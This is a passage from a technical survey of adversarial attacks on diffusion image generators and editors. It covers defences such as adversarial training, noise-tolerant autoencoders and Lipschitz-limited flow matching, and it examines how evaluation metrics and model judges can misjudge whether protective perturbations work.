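| PGD, 20 gradient steps | 55.7 / 22.7 | 134.5 / 55.8 | 248.1 / 128.6 |
| PGD, averaged over random noise | 57.6 / 25.9 | 132.7 / 61.2 | 248.6 / 132.6 |

Adversarial training cut FID by roughly half or more in every case, but generation still failed once the attack covered three quarters of the steps. If these are the models trained on clean CIFAR-10, the mildest attack improved the robust model's FID from 28.7 to 19.3. FID may then reflect restored texture as well as damage, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of robustness here.

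The attack also looks only one step ahead. A search for the perturbation that most changes the finished picture might do more harm.

Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training but doesn't slow generation. To shorten training, the team tried adding the penalty only in the last 100 epochs (passes through the training data). On faces with noise of 0.1, this gave an FID of 23.3, compared with 14.5 when the penalty was used throughout and 65.4 for the same schedule without the penalty. Being able to add the penalty late matters for large generators because few developers would retrain them from scratch.

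*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had already used adversarial training for another purpose, which was to prepare the denoiser for a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the denoiser receives real pictures with noise added, but during generation it receives its own imperfect outputs. According to Briglia and colleagues, the paper's loss is similar to theirs, but the paper did not demonstrate resistance to attacks.

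### Encoders and decoders that tolerate noise

Most of these experiments used small pixel-space models, so they did not involve an encoder, which Yang and colleagues consider the vulnerable part of latent diffusion models. Two methods from 2026 change how developers train the autoencoder.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, start from the random draw in the encoder, $z = \mu + \sigma n$. For small $\sigma$, the average reconstruction error is approximately

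$$\|x-\mathcal{D}(\mu)\|^2+\sigma^2\,T(\mu),$$

where $T(\mu)$ measures how strongly the decoder's output responds to small changes in the latent. Training can always lower this error by shrinking $\sigma$. Developers usually add a KL term, which pulls the latents towards a standard Gaussian, but they give it so little weight that $\sigma$ still falls almost to zero. The decoder then learns from nearly exact latents and may fail on the slightly wrong ones that a denoiser produces.

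The Variance Expansion loss replaces the KL term with $\lambda/\sigma^2$ (plus a tiny constant in the denominator), which grows quickly as $\sigma$ shrinks. The two forces balance when

$$2\sigma T(\mu)=\frac{2\lambda}{\sigma^3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma=\left(\frac{\lambda}{T(\mu)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Where the decoder is 16 times as sensitive by this measure, $\sigma$ is half as large. At the balance point, the two terms add up to $2\sqrt{\lambda T(\mu)}$, so training can also lower the loss by making the decoder less sensitive. Another small penalty keeps the latents from growing, since the encoder could otherwise spread them so far apart that even a large $\sigma$ would hardly matter.

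The team tested the loss on VA-VAE, an autoencoder whose latents follow the features of a pretrained vision network. With a small diffusion transformer, the FID of generated images improved from 19.9 to 15.5. Reconstructions became slightly less accurate, with PSNR falling from 27.4 to 26.5 dB.

Higher variance alone doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test, a stronger KL term gave an average $\sigma^2$ of 0.07, close to the 0.06 from Variance Expansion. Yet its FID was 23.2, no better than with a negligible KL weight, while Variance Expansion reached 18.9. The difference may come from adapting $\sigma$ to the decoder's sensitivity, dropping the pull towards a Gaussian, or a different overall scale of the latents.

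Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, expose the autoencoder to much heavier noise. They normalise the latent, mix it with Gaussian noise as $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$, and require two helper networks to recover information from the mixture:

$$L=L_{\text{VAE}}+1.5\,\big[1-\cos\big(F(z_t),S(x)\big)\big]+0.5\,\big[\,|G(z_t)-x|+\text{LPIPS}(G(z_t),x)\big].$$

$L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the ordinary autoencoder loss on clean latents. $F$ predicts $S(x)$, the features that a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, computes from the photo, and the cosine is an average over patches. $G$ reconstructs the photo itself. The gradients pass through the noisy latent to the encoder, so the encoder learns to store information where noise is less likely to hide it. If $\nu$ is the variance of the latents in some direction, the signal-to-noise ratio there is

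$$\frac{(1-t)^2\,\nu}{t^2}.$$

At $t=0.5$, a direction with variance 4 has a ratio of 4, while one with variance 0.25 has a ratio of 0.25. Information in the first direction is much easier to recover.

RoAR-VAE reconstructed photos with a PSNR of 32.9 dB and preserved 69% of small text correctly, compared with 31.1 dB and 52% for FLUX.1's autoencoder. Generators trained on RoAR-VAE's latents averaged 63.9 points on three tests of how well pictures match their prompts. Generators trained on latents from VA-VAE, the best competing autoencoder in the main comparison, averaged 61.7, and those trained on FLUX.1's latents averaged 52.9.

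The average was 50.5 without the helper networks, 58.5 when they received clean latents, and 63.9 when they received noisy ones, so the noise accounts for only about 40% of the gain.

Neither method has been tested against an adversary. Li and colleagues tested only the errors that arise in ordinary sampling, and Yue and colleagues tested only random Gaussian noise. Both disturbances enter after the encoder, which is trained only on unperturbed photos, and neither loss directly limits how far an altered photo can move the latent. VAE-Trans, the retrained encoder that Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested as a purifier, comes closer to defending against altered photos, because it was trained on noisy photos and then tested on adversarially protected ones.

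### Limiting how much a change can grow

An attacker looks for the worst direction in which to perturb the activations, whereas random noise tests only typical ones. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in any direction can grow. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 50 layers with a constant of 1.1 each could amplify a change by a factor of up to $1.1^{50}\approx 117$.

A known Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change a network's output, and no attack can exceed that limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built with such limits, notes that many defences without a guarantee appeared robust until researchers improved the attacks.

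*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a whole generation process. Its method, LipsFlower, restores blurred, noisy or compressed portraits with flow matching, where a network $v$ gives the direction of change at each moment. One version starts from the damaged photo with a little noise added, much as SDEdit does. The other starts from pure noise and receives the photo at every step, like FLUX Kontext.

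Suppose $v$ has a Lipschitz constant of $\rho$ with respect to the current picture. Over $N$ small steps, a difference between two pictures grows by a factor of at most $1+\rho/N$ per step. The total approaches $e^\rho$ as $N$ increases, which gives the bound for the version that starts from the photo:

$$\|R(y')-R(y)\|\le e^{\rho}\,\|y'-y\|.$$

$R(y)$ is the restored version of the photo $y$, and both runs use the same random noise. In the other version, the two runs start from the same picture, but the altered photo introduces new differences at every step. If $v$ has a constant of $\rho_c$ with respect to the photo, the bound is

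$$\|R(y')-R(y)\|\le \frac{\rho_c}{\rho}\,(e^{\rho}-1)\,\|y'-y\|.$$

For $\rho=2$ and $\rho_c=0.5$, the bounds are 7.4 and 1.6. Limiting $\rho_c$ alone isn't enough, because a large $\rho$ can amplify even a small difference.

To limit how much changes grow, LipsFlower scales down weight matrices that stretch their inputs too much and replaces the usual sum in each block, $h+F(h)$, with a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)h+\alpha F(h)$, where $\alpha$ is at most 0.1. If $F$ can amplify a change threefold, the sum can amplify it fourfold, but the average can amplify it at most 1.2-fold. Training also searches for shifts that strongly change $v$ and penalises the network when $v$ changes by more than 12 times the size of the shift.

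Hotegni and colleagues attacked the restorers on 3,000 damaged portraits, with an average (root-mean-square) pixel change of at most 0.01 of the brightness range. The gain in the table is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. Each pair gives the ordinary version, then LipsFlower:

| Measure | Starts from the photo | Receives the photo at every step |
|---|---|---|
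| Average gain | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Largest gain | 1.74 / 1.16 | 0.95 / 0.56 |
| LPIPS change in the output | 0.016 / 0.012 | 0.003 / 0.002 |
| PSNR without an attack (dB) | 25.8 / 25.5 | 25.7 / 23.4 |
| FID without an attack | 37.1 / 40.8 | 40.2 / 57.0 |

LipsFlower mainly reduced the worst-case gain. Image quality fell modestly in the version that starts from the photo and much more in the other version, where the average gain even rose. A low gain alone doesn't show that a restorer works well, since one that always drew the same face would have a gain of zero.

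Most of the improvement came from the architectural changes. For the version that starts from the photo, they alone lowered the largest gain from 1.74 to 1.31, and adding the penalty lowered it to 1.16. Using the penalty without the new architecture raised the average gain.

The theory gives no useful guarantee for the trained network, and Hotegni and colleagues say that LipsFlower has no global guarantee. Even if the penalty's threshold of 12 held everywhere, the bound on the gain would be $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, while the measured gains are around 1 or less.

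The attack was also weak. In each round, it tried a random change to all pixels and the opposite change, then moved towards whichever damaged the output more, without using gradients. With 20 rounds of two queries each, it had little chance of finding the worst direction among 786,432 pixel values. PGD with full access to the model could reveal much larger gains.

*Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) takes a stricter approach, using denoisers that provably shrink the difference between any two inputs. Under perturbations computed from gradients, their output error grew much more slowly than that of two standard restoration networks, Restormer and DnCNN. This property suits photo restoration, but a generator that draws both cats and dogs can hardly have it, because some neighbouring noise arrays have to lead to different animals.

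### Attackers who know the defence

The methods protect different parts of the generator, and their tests are far from equally demanding:

| Method | Main target | Disturbance in the tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Denoiser | Gradient attacks between denoising steps | Smoother pictures, 2.5 times the training time |
| Variance Expansion | Decoder | Ordinary sampling errors | Slightly less accurate reconstructions |
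| RoAR-VAE | Encoder | Random noise in the latents | Two helper networks during training |
| LipsFlower | Whole path from photo to output | Attack on the photo through queries | Lower image quality, especially when the photo enters at every step |

Only Briglia and colleagues gave the attacker the defended model's weights. LipsFlower's attacker could query the defended model but had no access to its internals. No test combined a robust encoder with a gradient attack on the photo, although most protective perturbations rely on that attack.

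Someone who wants to edit a protected photo could also train the editor to tolerate that photo's perturbation. Qiu and colleagues tested this against their own protection, VOID, by fine-tuning the encoder, decoder and U-Net together to reproduce the protected photo, which looks almost the same as the original. Training used about 79 GB of graphics memory and made no progress for more than 70 steps. Pulling the encoder's output towards a standard Gaussian sped up training, but the edited pictures were still severely blurred. The editor learned from the protected photo alone, so the result doesn't rule out that training on many photos and perturbations would work.

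None of these studies edited activations inside the network. Briglia and colleagues came closest by altering the noisy picture between steps, which also requires control of the running generator, but their changes still entered through the denoiser's input. Adversarial training of this kind exposes later layers only to activations that some altered input can produce, so it does not ensure robustness to others. Limits on each layer could help more, because they also restrict how much a shift inside the network grows before it reaches the output, but they would not help against an attacker who makes the shift larger.

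## Measuring the damage

Researchers can score an attack by how much it changes the generator's activations or the picture, by the picture's quality, by how well the picture matches the prompt, or by a person's judgement. These scores often conflict. Many studies of protective perturbations edit both the protected photo and the original, then count a larger distance between the two results as better protection, a convention that Zhang, Dong and colleagues state explicitly. But a large distance may not mean that the protection worked, because someone who asks an editor to add a hat may be just as happy with a different hat.

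### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) measured how well edited images matched the prompt. They protected everyday photos with PhotoGuard and paintings with Mist and Glaze, which aim to prevent the imitation of artists. They then edited protected and unprotected pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five random seeds.

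The everyday photos came from Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned pictures. A language model wrote two new prompts for each photo, one close to the original caption and one far from it. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far prompt described two cats on a couch. A separate test used prompts for a new style, such as Cubism, on other photos and on the paintings.

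Two scores measured the fit. CLIP-S is a rescaled CLIP score, and PAC-S++ is a similar score from a model that also learned from generated examples. The team calculated the relative change

$$\frac{S(\text{edit of protected picture}) - S(\text{edit of original})}{S(\text{edit of original})}.$$

For the Flickr8k photos, the average change was positive with both kinds of prompt and both scores. The table gives the share of pictures whose fit to the prompt stayed the same or improved:

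| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photos, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard | Photos, far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard | Photos, new style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist | Paintings, new style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze | Paintings, new style | 54% | 57% |

If protection had no effect on the fit, the fit would improve about half the time. These shares measure only the direction of the change, so the average improvement could be very small even with a share of 54%.

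### Is extra noise the cause?

The team attributes the better fit to the perturbation acting as additional noise in the latent. The denoiser follows the prompt when it replaces noisy areas with new content, so more noise gives the prompt more influence. In the published example, the protected photo's latents do look noisier at every step. The team also replaced the PhotoGuard perturbations with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 5 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The fit again improved on average in every setting, so the effect doesn't require a perturbation computed from gradients.

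This explanation accounts less well for other results. In the 2023 comparison of Stable Diffusion's modules, which used the same model, random noise with a budget of about 25/255 lowered the CLIP score from 34.7 to 34.2, and every attack lowered it too. Hong and colleagues tested seven protections with nine combinations of inversion and editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The fit improved in 13 of the 63 cases and worsened in 50. All 13 came from two combinations that often fail to preserve the source photo even when it is unprotected.

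The perturbation seems to add too little noise to matter much when editing begins. Suppose it shifts latent values by 0.31 and editing starts at step 700. Scaling at that step leaves about a fifth of the shift, or 0.06. The editor's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.98, so the perturbation raises the total standard deviation by only 0.2%. Its share could grow later, though, if the denoiser removes the editor's noise but not the perturbation.

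A simpler explanation is that the perturbation weakens the source image's influence on the output. A photo of a girl conflicts with a prompt for two cats, so reducing the photo's influence makes the prompt easier to follow. This would explain why the fit to the prompt improved more often with prompts far from the source than with close ones.

DeContext, which deliberately weakens the link to the source, can have the same effect. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on FLUX Kontext with 20 portraits and 15 edits of each. PickScore, a model's estimate of how well a picture matches a description of the requested edit, rose from 21.05 to 21.84. But the share of edits that a vision-language model judged successful fell from 82% to 21%. An edit counted as successful only if it also preserved the person's identity and unrelated content.

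A better fit to the prompt therefore doesn't prove that a protection has failed. A user could generate a picture of two cats on a couch from text alone, without the photo of the girl. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues show that prompts still work on protected pictures. They argue that the edits also share content with the originals, but their scores measure only the fit to the prompt.

### How scores mislead

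Scores that compare pixels or small windows, such as PSNR and SSIM, penalise harmless changes of composition. Suppose two equally good edits show the same fence of light and dark slats, with brightness 0.75 and 0.25, but the fence is shifted by one slat in the second. Every pixel differs by 0.5, so the PSNR is only 6 dB. SSIM is close to −1, its lowest value, because light and dark have changed places everywhere.

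*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "make her a witch". The edits of two protected versions of a photo had PSNRs of 14.5 and 21.3 dB relative to the edit of the original. Both protections failed, because the woman still became a witch each time, though with features such as a pointed hat instead of heavy make-up.

LPIPS also measures how much two images differ, not whether an edit failed. The table compares it with the share of edits that two vision-language models both classified as ignoring the instruction or badly degraded. The first three rows come from Dong and colleagues and the last from *SPIN*.

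| Comparison | LPIPS | Edits judged disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix: ACE, then Mist | 0.43, 0.44 | 68%, 64% |
| SD3, PhotoGuard's encoder attack: original prompts, then new ones | 0.38, 0.46 | 63%, 54% |
| HQ-Edit, EditShield: original prompts, then new ones | 0.59, 0.63 | 88%, 45% |
| SD3: Mist, then AdvDM | 0.53, 0.54 | 56%, 84% |

Dong and colleagues cite the comparison between ACE and Mist as evidence against LPIPS, but with only 100 photos, both differences could be due to chance. The other rows are more convincing. With new prompts, edits of photos protected by EditShield differed more from edits of the unprotected photos, yet the protection worked only about half as often.

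FID compares sets of pictures, so it can miss mix-ups within a set. If an editor edited every user's portrait correctly but swapped the results so that everyone received someone else's, the set of pictures would be unchanged, and the FID between the sets before and after the swap would be zero.

BRISQUE doesn't use a reference picture, as *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026) notes, so it can't detect that a natural-looking picture is unrelated to its source. When Dong and colleagues prompted HQ-Edit to make a woman look like a zombie, the model produced a hallway after their protection was applied. A sharp picture of a hallway can still get a good BRISQUE score. In the 2025 study of prompt fit, the edited pictures scored better on BRISQUE than the original photos, at 17.9 against 22.3 (lower is better).

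CLIP scores can fail to reflect a requested edit. Dong and colleagues show an example where the description included a crown, yet CLIP gave the unedited photo a higher score than the edited version that had one. Hong and colleagues add that CLIP can score badly distorted pictures highly, although a very low score is good evidence that the picture doesn't match the prompt.

Face similarity can mislead in both directions. Abdel Magid and colleagues' method, Copying As Defense, increases attention to the source in early blocks so that the editor reproduces the source instead of editing it. A perfect copy would completely block the edit but have a face similarity of nearly 1. In practice the copies are often flawed, and similarity on the FLUX Kontext portraits fell to 0.33.

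### Using a model as the judge

Dong and colleagues propose replacing distance scores with the rate of disrupted edits, as judged by models. They compared the models' judgments with those of three people on 150 edits. People agreed with each other on 76% of the final judgments and with the models on 74%. This is only moderate agreement, because two judges who each labeled 70% of edits as disrupted at random would agree 58% of the time.

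The results also depend on what the judge is asked. *SPIN* asked the models whether the edit had failed to follow the instruction and whether severe artefacts made it unusable. Neither question covers identity, so a flawless picture of a stranger could count as a failed protection. Abdel Magid and colleagues include identity in their definition, but their judge may not have applied it reliably. When full-body photos protected with PhotoGuard were edited with FIBO Edit, average face similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.46, while the share of edits judged successful stayed at about 81%. Either the judge overlooked changed faces or the face-recognition network is unreliable on small faces.

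Disruption rates from different papers are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues report that PhotoGuard's encoder attack disrupted 51% of InstructPix2Pix edits made with new prompts, while *SPIN* reports 82%. For EditShield, the rates are 36% and 79%, respectively. The perturbation budgets were almost the same, but the photos, prompts, number of search steps and judges differed.

Neither set of results includes the failure rate for unprotected photos. In the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, about 19% of unprotected edits failed. If the failure rate were the same here, a disruption rate of 36% would mean that protection stopped only about 21% of the edits that would otherwise have worked.

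### Scores inside the generator

A score based on activations could reveal a disturbance before it reaches the picture, but the denoiser can still remove the disturbance later. In one pixel-space model, for example, the later steps corrected a fine checkerboard pattern. The effect of a disturbance also depends on which blocks are disturbed. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same early blocks of FLUX Kontext to compute perturbations that either lowered or raised attention to the source. Trying to lower it reduced the rate of successful edits only from 81.6% to 80.7%, while raising it reduced the rate to 5.1%. DeContext also lowers attention to the source, but in later blocks, and it reduced the rate to 25% on the same kind of photos.

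*When Geometry Aligns* (Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish, 2026) proposes three scores for the stability of hidden activations. Its experiments flip a grid of activations horizontally, then run the remaining layers. A U-Net's skip connections join activations from the network's two halves, so flipping only one half could combine a dog facing left with a dog facing right. Flipping both keeps them aligned.

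Let $A$ be the normal activations, $\tilde A$ those after the intervention, and $T^{-1}$ the operation that undoes the flip. Let $m(p)$ be the share of the total absolute activation at position $p$, and $\mu$ the centre of mass. For a single picture, the scores are

$$\text{SCS} = \text{mean}\,\big|A - T^{-1}(\tilde A)\big|, \qquad \text{Drift} = \|\mu - \tilde\mu\|^2, \qquad \text{AMS} = \sum_p m(p)\,\|p-\mu\|^2,$$

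where $\tilde\mu$ is the centre of mass after the flip has been undone.

Self-Consistency Shift (SCS) detects any change in the values but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, doubling every activation gives a large SCS but has no effect on a layer that first divides its input by the standard deviation. Drift detects whether the overall activity has shifted to one side. Activation Mass Scatter (AMS) measures how widely the activity is spread. If activity at one point splits into equal halves that move three positions to the left and right, Drift stays at zero, while AMS rises from 0 to 9.

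Faramarzi and colleagues measured these scores while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 500 pet photos, with seven training variants and three seeds. Aligned flips in half of the training batches gave the best balance between stable activations and accurate noise estimates. The team generated 105,000 pictures to compare FID, CLIP scores and variety, and found no loss of quality from these flips. It plotted the internal scores and image scores but reported no correlation between them, so the experiment doesn't show that a high SCS, AMS or Drift predicts visible damage. For transformers, the team instead reported attention maps, a classifier's accuracy and the FID of a small diffusion model of handwritten digits, which was 5.29 with flips during training, compared with a published 5.54 without them.

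Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, use a different test for activation steering. They generate a picture from known starting noise $z_T$, run the denoising process backwards from the finished picture, and compare the recovered noise $\hat z_T$ with the original:

$$\text{Inv-Stab} = \cos(z_T,\hat z_T).$$

A low value means that inversion no longer recovers the starting noise, so the intervention has disturbed the path from noise to image. Because the test uses the whole path, it can't identify which layer is responsible.

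Wu and Summa tested 553 combinations of prompt and seed at seven steering strengths. Across all strengths, the score correlated with perceptual scores at more than 0.65 in absolute value, because stronger steering changes both the picture and the recovered noise. At any fixed strength, the correlation was below 0.12, so the score is almost useless for telling which of several equally steered pictures changed most. Wu and Summa present the test as a diagnostic rather than a measure of quality, and they did not ask people to judge the pictures.

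Mahalanobis distance comes closest to measuring whether activations are unusual, but researchers have mostly applied it at the two ends of the generator. Penalising the distance of StyleGAN codes made edits more realistic, although distant codes could still give good copies. At the other end, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses it to judge finished pictures to which a model has added adverse conditions. An embedding network converts each picture into a vector, and the score subtracts the vector's distance from a general set of adverse-condition pictures from its distance to the target condition:

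$$d_{\text{relative}} = d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{background}}.$$

The subtraction cancels features that all these pictures share, which could otherwise dominate the distance. The resulting score measures how realistic the finished picture is, not whether the generator's activations were unusual. None of the attacks on diffusion editors described here was reported with a Mahalanobis or density score for hidden activations, so it is unknown whether such a score would predict damage. Testing this would require recording activations from many ordinary edits, computing how far the activations from attacked edits are from them, and checking whether that distance predicts how people judge the results of attacks of the same strength.

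### What a sound test needs

A test of an attack or protection should include unaltered photos and photos with random noise of the same size as the perturbation being tested. In *SPIN*, random noise changed SD3's edits by an LPIPS distance of 0.28, compared with 0.33 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 0.32 for EditShield. Most of the change in those two cases may therefore depend little on the direction of the perturbation.

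Random noise can have the same per-pixel limit as a PGD perturbation but a smaller overall size. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a root-mean-square size of 4.6/255, while PGD pushes many pixels to the limit. Adding or subtracting the full 8/255 at random for each pixel would match PGD more closely.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) uses the same seed for the protected and unprotected edits, which isolates the effect of the perturbation. But the test should repeat this comparison with several seeds that the search did not use, and report the best result a user could get from several attempts. If a protection stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries five times has a 41% chance of at least one success.

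The number of photos also affects how precise the averages are and which metrics can be used. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, LPIPS varied between photos with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so an average over 100 photos has a standard error of about 0.007. The paper omits FID because 100 pictures are too few for it.

Tests should also use new prompts, because testing only on the original ones can make a protection look far more useful than it is. When Dong and colleagues changed the prompts in their tests on SD3, the disruption rate fell from 50% to 26% for EditShield and from 79% to 65% for their own protection.

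The opponent should know the defence. In a test of a protective perturbation, the opponent should try several purifiers and adapt the editor to the perturbation. In a test of a defended editor, the opponent should compute gradients through the whole system, including any purification. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) tests JPEG compression, resizing and both together. These tests are a minimum because they leave out deliberate purification. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against ordinary processing or deliberate purification.

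People should also check a sample of the results. Lee and colleagues asked people to rank five protections by effectiveness, with 5 as the best score. Their universal pattern averaged 3.86 and PhotoGuard's encoder attack 2.49, although their LPIPS distances in the main automatic test were almost the same (0.61 and 0.58). Judges should see the source, the instruction and the result without knowing whether the photo was protected. They should say separately whether the edit follows the instruction, whether it still shows the same person or object, and whether its quality is good enough to use.
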